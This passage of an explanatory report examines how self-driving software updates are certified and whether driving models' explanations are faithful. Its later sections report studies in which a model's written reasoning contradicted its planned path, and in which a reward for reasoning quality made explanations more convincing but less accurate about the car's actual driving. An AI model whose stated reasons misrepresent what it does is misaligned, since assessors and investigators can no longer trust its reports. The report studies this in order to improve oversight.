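However, a silent trial is an open-loop test, so it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new software. It can also miss a fault if it runs at the wrong time of year. An update released on 20 August introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, whose remedy is still under investigation. A silent trial in July would have encountered few school buses during the summer break.

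In a staged release, a few cars get the new version first. Suppose 30 cars out of 3,000 receive it, each drives 150 miles a day, and the update causes a dangerous error once every 100,000 miles. The 30 cars would have to drive 300,000 miles in total, which would take 67 days, for a 95% chance that the error occurs at least once. If the whole fleet had the update, the error would occur four or five times a day. A small first stage therefore limits the harm but may end before anyone has seen the fault. Meanwhile, the other 2,970 cars keep using the outdated model.

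### UN Regulation No. 156

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates for vehicles in general and manufacturers' systems for managing them. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, but doesn't bind Waymo's self-certified American fleet.

The regulation uses an identification number, the RXSWIN, for software that matters to an approval. For example, the number for steering software starts with RX79 because steering falls under Regulation No. 79, according to the testing company UL Solutions. The manufacturer must always be able to show which software versions belong to each number. It must also assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension, according to the software company itemis. This applies to updates installed in a workshop and those sent over the air.

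UL Solutions adds that the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or is interrupted. But a retrained detector can install correctly and still miss more cyclists than the old version did, and the manufacturer will not know to go back unless its tests or monitoring reveal the problem.

The details are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* summarises a paper on how to interpret the amended regulation. Under the paper's interpretation, an update to a registered vehicle requires an RXSWIN for every approval that the manufacturer assesses during the update, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for that system. The paper also proposes dropping a duty to declare each change of software version. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, identifies ISO 24089 as the closest matching standard in its guidance, *Cyber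 Security and Software Updating*.

### Does each update need a new safety argument?

WP.29's advice against significant changes without renewed certification leaves room for disagreement about what counts as significant in a retrained model.

On a strict view, every retraining requires a new safety argument. An engineer who changes conventional headlight code can often show that the brakes don't use it. But retraining a detector to recognize scooters may change every weight, so nobody can show that its detection of other objects is unaffected, and the old test results apply only to the previous model.

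On a looser view, the developer can keep the argument and replace the evidence. If the argument requires the detector to find wheelchair users within 0.2 seconds, that requirement still applies after retraining, and the developer can run the new model on the same recorded encounters. A separate rule for keeping a safe distance may not need a new proof. The developer would write a new argument only if the update changed the operational design domain, the system's design or the hazards it has to handle.

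The looser view seems right for small, frequent updates if the developer reruns all the tests, not just those for scooters. It is less convincing when a new prediction method replaces an old one, because other parts of the software may depend on how the old method behaves. Engineers writing a new argument would then have to re-examine those dependencies.

A long review can also leave a known fault on the road. Suppose a drifted model causes two dangerous events a week and a full review takes eight weeks. Waiting for the review would allow 16 events. If an immediate update would fix the fault but had a 5% chance of introducing a new one that caused ten events a week for eight weeks, the expected number of events would be 0.05 × 80 = 4, so the quick update would be better. At a 20% chance, both choices would lead to an expected 16 events.

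The developer can partly avoid this choice by first restricting where the cars drive, which makes waiting safer but loses it business. If the drift affects every street, the developer may have to stop the service or accept one of the two risks. The chance that an update introduces a new fault then matters most. Developers can estimate it from their past releases, and an authority could ask for that record before letting them skip a full review.

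## Whether an assessor must understand the model

An authority can learn from a developer's release record how often updates introduced faults, but not why. People disagree about whether the authority also needs to know why a model behaves as it does, partly because explanations serve three different purposes.

Engineers looking for a fault before release can use a rough hint, because they can check it with an experiment and lose only an afternoon if it is wrong. An assessor judging a safety case needs an explanation that also holds in situations nobody has tested. An investigator reconstructing a crash needs to know why the model produced one particular output, and an explanation that is usually right may be wrong about that output.

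All of them need faithful explanations, meaning ones that reflect what the model did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that researchers often confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours the pixels that influenced an output. An engineer can make one by calculating how much the "pedestrian" score would change if each pixel changed slightly, or by covering one patch of the picture at a time and recording how far the score falls. If the map for a correctly detected woman highlights the zebra crossing instead of her body, the engineer has reason to suspect that the detector relies on crossings.

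A convincing saliency map may have little to do with what the network learned. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drawing the map again. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that explains recognition should change. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same map. These maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, which an untrained filter can also do.

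An explanation method must pass this kind of test to be faithful, but passing is not enough, according to *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023). For example, it should also give similar explanations for similar inputs.

Another test, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) credits to Yeh and colleagues, uses the map to predict what will happen when somebody alters the picture:

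infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

Here s(x) is the model's score for picture x, I is what the tester removes, and φ is the influence the map gives to each part of the picture. The first term is the predicted fall in the score, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall.

Suppose a map credits the woman's body with 0.5 of the score and the crossing with 0.1. When the tester blanks out the crossing, the score falls by 0.6, but when the tester blanks out her body, it falls by only 0.1. The detector was relying mainly on the crossing, although the map made it look sound. The squared errors are 0.25 and 0.16, and the infidelity is their average, about 0.2. A perfect map would score zero.

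The result depends on how the tester removes things from the image. The training data probably contained no crossings covered by grey rectangles, so the rectangle itself may cause part of the fall.

Heat maps are most useful to engineers. Each map covers a single image, so an assessor who has seen 500 good ones still can't be sure that the next 500 would look the same.

### Concepts and readable outputs

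Engineers can also test whether a network uses a particular concept. If they suspect that wheels make a detector less likely to report a person, they collect pictures with and without wheels and record the network's internal values for each. They find the direction that leads from the values without wheels to the values with them, then shift the values for pictures of wheelchair users slightly in that direction. If the "pedestrian" score falls for 90 of 100 people, the suspicion is probably correct. As a control, they repeat the test with two random groups of pictures, which should show no such effect.

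This is more useful to an assessor than a heat map because it covers a whole class of pictures. But it can test only the concepts that somebody thought of.

An assessor may not need to look inside the network. A safety case can include the readable rules from the monitor by Salvi and colleagues, each with an error rate and a typical example of the conditions it covers, such as a city street by day in clear weather. The rules don't explain why a detector fails in snow, but an assessor deciding whether to allow the car to drive in snow doesn't need the reason if the error rate comes from enough pictures.

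Investigators learn the most from readable intermediate outputs, such as object lists and occupancy maps (grids that show which patches of ground are probably occupied). The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash step by step because Uber's system had logged its labels and predicted paths.

These outputs are less informative if the planner also uses information that isn't in them. Waymo's decoder, for example, receives embeddings as well as objects. A log from such a system might list a pedestrian correctly even though something else determined the path. Engineers can check by deleting the pedestrian from the list and rerunning the planner. If the path stays the same, the list doesn't explain how the planner treated the pedestrian.

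### A model that drove well without looking

A model can score well for the wrong reason. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained a vision-language model on about 50,000 scenes from the nuPlan dataset, with a written explanation for each recorded path. They also trained versions without some of the inputs or without the explanations, then tested them in simulations where the other road users moved as recorded. The table gives the scores over three seconds.

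| Camera images | Written reasoning | Car's speed, past motion and route | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 92.38 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 92.60 |
| No | No | Yes | 92.54 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 79.19 |

The version without cameras could not detect a red light or a pedestrian, yet it scored as well as the full version on this measure. The car's recent motion usually reveals what the human driver was doing. If the car is already slowing down, the driver has probably seen a reason to brake, and a model that continues the braking will match the recording. But when the model has to start braking itself, there is no earlier braking for it to copy.

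De Haan and colleagues described causal confusion in 2019 with the example of a driving model whose input images include the brake light on the dashboard. The model learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is a result of braking.

Song and colleagues then mirrored the car's past sideways motion but left the images unchanged. One version that writes out its reasoning planned the opposite manoeuvre. In every case they inspected, its written reasoning correctly supported one direction while its planned path went the other way.

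These were the researchers' own models, and three seconds is short enough for copying to work well. A robotaxi that drove by copying would soon run a red light. The experiment is still a reason to be cautious about driving scores, because the blind model's score did not reveal the fault.

### How Alpamayo produces its reasoning

In *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026), NVIDIA says that the written explanations from its Alpamayo models improve safety auditing. These explanations would help all three groups if they reflected what determined the vehicle's path.

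*Alpamayo-R1* describes the model as two networks. The first receives the camera images and the car's recent motion and writes a short text, for instance that the car will move right to avoid construction barriers. The second, which is smaller, starts with a random path and refines it in ten steps, using the first network's internal values for the images, the motion and the text. The text can therefore influence the path, but the second network can also use the images without using the text.

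NVIDIA tried to make the model's path match its text by using a reward during training. A program translates the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compares them with the actions in the text. The model gets a reward of 1 if both speed and direction match, and 0 otherwise.

Before this training, a small version of the model had an average consistency of 0.62. NVIDIA first rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, graded by another AI model. The grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but consistency fell to 0.53. Adding the consistency reward raised consistency to 0.85.

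The fall to 0.53 should worry assessors, because it means a developer can make explanations more convincing while making them less accurate about what the car does. A score of 0.85 does not prove that the text determines the path, because the model can also receive the reward for describing a path it would have chosen anyway.

The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that in some other designs the model derives both the path and the text from the same visual information. The path doesn't depend on the text, which may only justify the action afterwards.

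### Editing the text to see whether the path changes

The most direct test is to change only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted the text, had a language model rewrite the decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), negated the decision with a fixed template, or replaced it with one from another scene. Because any change of wording can move the path a little, they also measured the effect of paraphrasing the text and subtracted it.

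The table shows how far the path moved on average, as a percentage of how far it moved when the researchers blanked out the cameras. The percentages are calculated from the published distances. The last column shows how often the unedited model's path ended on the side its text had stated.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Path matched stated side |
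|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 19% | 18% | 14% | 71 of 155 |
| ORION (different dataset) | 7% | −1% | 4% | 1% | Too few cases |

AutoVLA's path usually agreed with its text, but changing the text's meaning affected the path much less than removing the text did. The text and the path probably agree because both come from the same images. An assessor who checked only for agreement would wrongly conclude that the text explained the path.

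Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Changing the meaning of its text moved the path consistently, but the path matched the side stated in the text in fewer than half the cases. Deleting the text moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did, so the model could apparently find much the same path from the images alone.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between text and path is weak, because even the largest effect of changing the text's meaning was only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, since blanking every camera removes nearly all the model's information about the road, whereas moving from one side of the lane to the other should change the path only slightly. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of its path by an average of 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a lane. But the average measures only distance, so it doesn't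 show whether the car moved to the side the new text specified.

The last column may also underrate the Alpamayo models. A car that moves left within its lane on a road bending right still ends up to the right of where it started. This would affect AutoVLA's figure less if the model's statements were mostly about turns at junctions.

Manalu and colleagues also removed the object named in the text, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images. The new text consistently left the object out, but the new path did not always match the new text. The text therefore responds to the scene and is useful for checking what the model recognised, even though it is a poor guide to why the car moved as it did.

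Other experiments point in different directions:

- *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that removing the reasoning from two driving models left their paths nearly intact, and calls the reasoning "functionally decorative".
- VLADriveBench, as Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) report in *Drive the Thoughts*, found that reasoning does influence the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION. This fits the table fairly well.
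- Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, compared Alpamayo's outputs on 200 samples before and after reward training. The paths often became more accurate even where the text stayed the same or got worse.

The link evidently varies between models and even between versions of one model. By August 2026, NVIDIA's family also included Alpamayo 2 Super, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026). A result for version 1.5 may not apply to Alpamayo 2 Super, so a developer who cites written reasoning in a safety case would have to repeat the test for each release.

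### Using a mismatch as an alarm

Written reasoning could still be useful if a mismatch between text and path warned of danger. Yu and colleagues collected 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes and checked them by hand. They counted a text as reliable if its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre was safe and the reasons supported it. Fifty texts failed, 43 of them at least partly because they made claims the scene did not support. Of the 75 texts about keeping to a lane, 61 were reliable, compared with only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

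Twenty-six of the 100 reliable texts did not match the path. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. An alarm that flagged exactly these 26 mismatches would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths and raised 19 false alarms.

The result is promising for such a simple check, but Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so the rates don't apply to ordinary driving. They had also already removed the unreliable texts by hand, which isn't possible in a moving car. The check raises no alarm if the text wrongly describes the lane as clear and the path matches the text.

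*Lost in Fog* (2026) tested a related alarm by disturbing Alpamayo-R1's sensor data in eight ways across 1,996 clips. When the explanation changed, the path moved by an average of 21.8 metres, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. A severe disturbance could change both, so this doesn't show that the explanation controls the path. The alarm also needs the model's output from an undisturbed view of the same scene for comparison, which a car in real fog doesn't have.

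A logged explanation of why a car braked gives investigators a hypothesis to test. If they have the sensor data and the exact software version, they can rerun the scene without the object given as the reason and see whether the car still brakes. A data recorder that stores only speed and braking would not allow this.

### The arguments for requiring understanding

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user usually can't tell where. She added that interpretable models often lose little or no accuracy.

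The first part of this argument is sound, and the experiments on written reasoning support it. The claim about accuracy is strongest for data such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, where every entry has a meaning. A single pixel has no meaning by itself, so Rudin's argument is much weaker for a pedestrian detector than for the planner, which can work from an object list. The RSS distance rule, for example, is a formula that an assessor can read and dispute. An assessor could reasonably demand readable rules for emergency braking without demanding a readable detector.

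Another argument is that assessors can judge how a model will perform in untested situations only if they know how it reaches its outputs. Suppose a detector finds all 3,000 pedestrians in a test, and all of them are on zebra crossings. Its score would be the same whether it relied on the pedestrians' bodies or on the crossings, but only in the first case should the result carry over to streets without crossings.

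This is the best reason to care about explanations, but it holds only if the explanations are faithful and complete. A detector may recognise pedestrians by their bodies in most pictures and by the crossings in difficult ones. An assessor would have to sample the explanations widely to discover this, and would have the same doubts about unusual scenes as with ordinary tests.

Faithful reasoning might also make the car drive better. Foutter and colleagues trained a model to keep its description of the scene, its reasons and its path consistent. On artificial rare scenes, it responded to changes 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

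Governments have disagreed about this for years. At a 2022 meeting of a UN working party, France called transparency the basis for trust in AI, and the International Telecommunication Union stressed that it is important to understand how AI works. The United States questioned whether AI needed regulating, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

### The arguments against

Opponents of requiring assessors to understand the model point out that human drivers aren't assessed that way either. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour, without finding out how the learner's brain recognises a cyclist.

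But the examiner can assume that a person who stops for a child in a blue coat will stop for one in a red coat, because human vision works in much the same way in everyone and we have long experience of it. Nobody can assume that a network will be this consistent. The lidar detector trained in Germany had found thousands of cars correctly, yet it drew boxes that were too small for American cars. A network's blind spot also affects the whole fleet, so it can endanger more people than a learner's.

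Explanations can also mislead, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns of this when a user has to decide whether to trust an output. The experiments support this warning, since heat maps persisted after the network lost everything it had learned, and one model's reasoning got better grades as it became less consistent with the model's driving. An assessor might approve a car because its explanations were fluent. The International Transport Forum's recommendation that driving systems be able to explain their decisions could therefore do harm unless developers also have to show that the explanations are faithful.

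The third objection is that behaviour is firmer evidence, since a car either hits the dummy or doesn't. This is true, but ordinary behavioural scores missed the fault in Song and colleagues' blind model. The researchers exposed it by withholding and altering inputs, without having to understand the network's internal calculations or trust its explanations.

An assessor could use the same approach. To find out whether a detector relies on zebra crossings, the assessor could show it the same people, in the same clothes and light, with and without a crossing beneath them. If the miss rate rises from 1% to 10% without the crossing, the detector relies on crossings, whatever its heat maps look like. Such paired tests would be a practical way to address the UN draft's entry on black-box behaviour. The assessor would not need to understand the model's weights, but would need permission to run the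 model on altered inputs, which developers may resist.

Somebody must still suspect that the crossing affects the model's output before running a paired test on it. Heat maps, concept tests and written reasoning are useful for suggesting what to test, because even an unfaithful explanation does little harm if the assessor tests it before relying on it.

### What assessors can do with explanations

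Yu and colleagues' study gives some idea of how well people can judge written reasoning. Two of the researchers practised on 20 examples. One then labelled the rest, and the other independently labelled ten of those. They agreed on whether the text was reliable in nine of the ten. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small and both researchers had written the criteria. They were also judging whether the text suited the scene, which is much easier than judging whether it had determined the path.

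A trial with real assessors would be more informative. Researchers could plant a known fault in a detector, such as a reliance on crossings, and ask assessors to find it. One group would get only test results, and the other would also get explanations. If explanations raised the share who found the fault from 40% to 70%, a trial with about 40 assessors in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

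A third group should get explanations from a network with random weights. If its members felt as confident as those given real explanations, but found no more faults than those given none, the explanations would be making assessors more confident without helping them find faults. The researchers should also include detectors without a planted fault, to see how often each group rejects a sound one.
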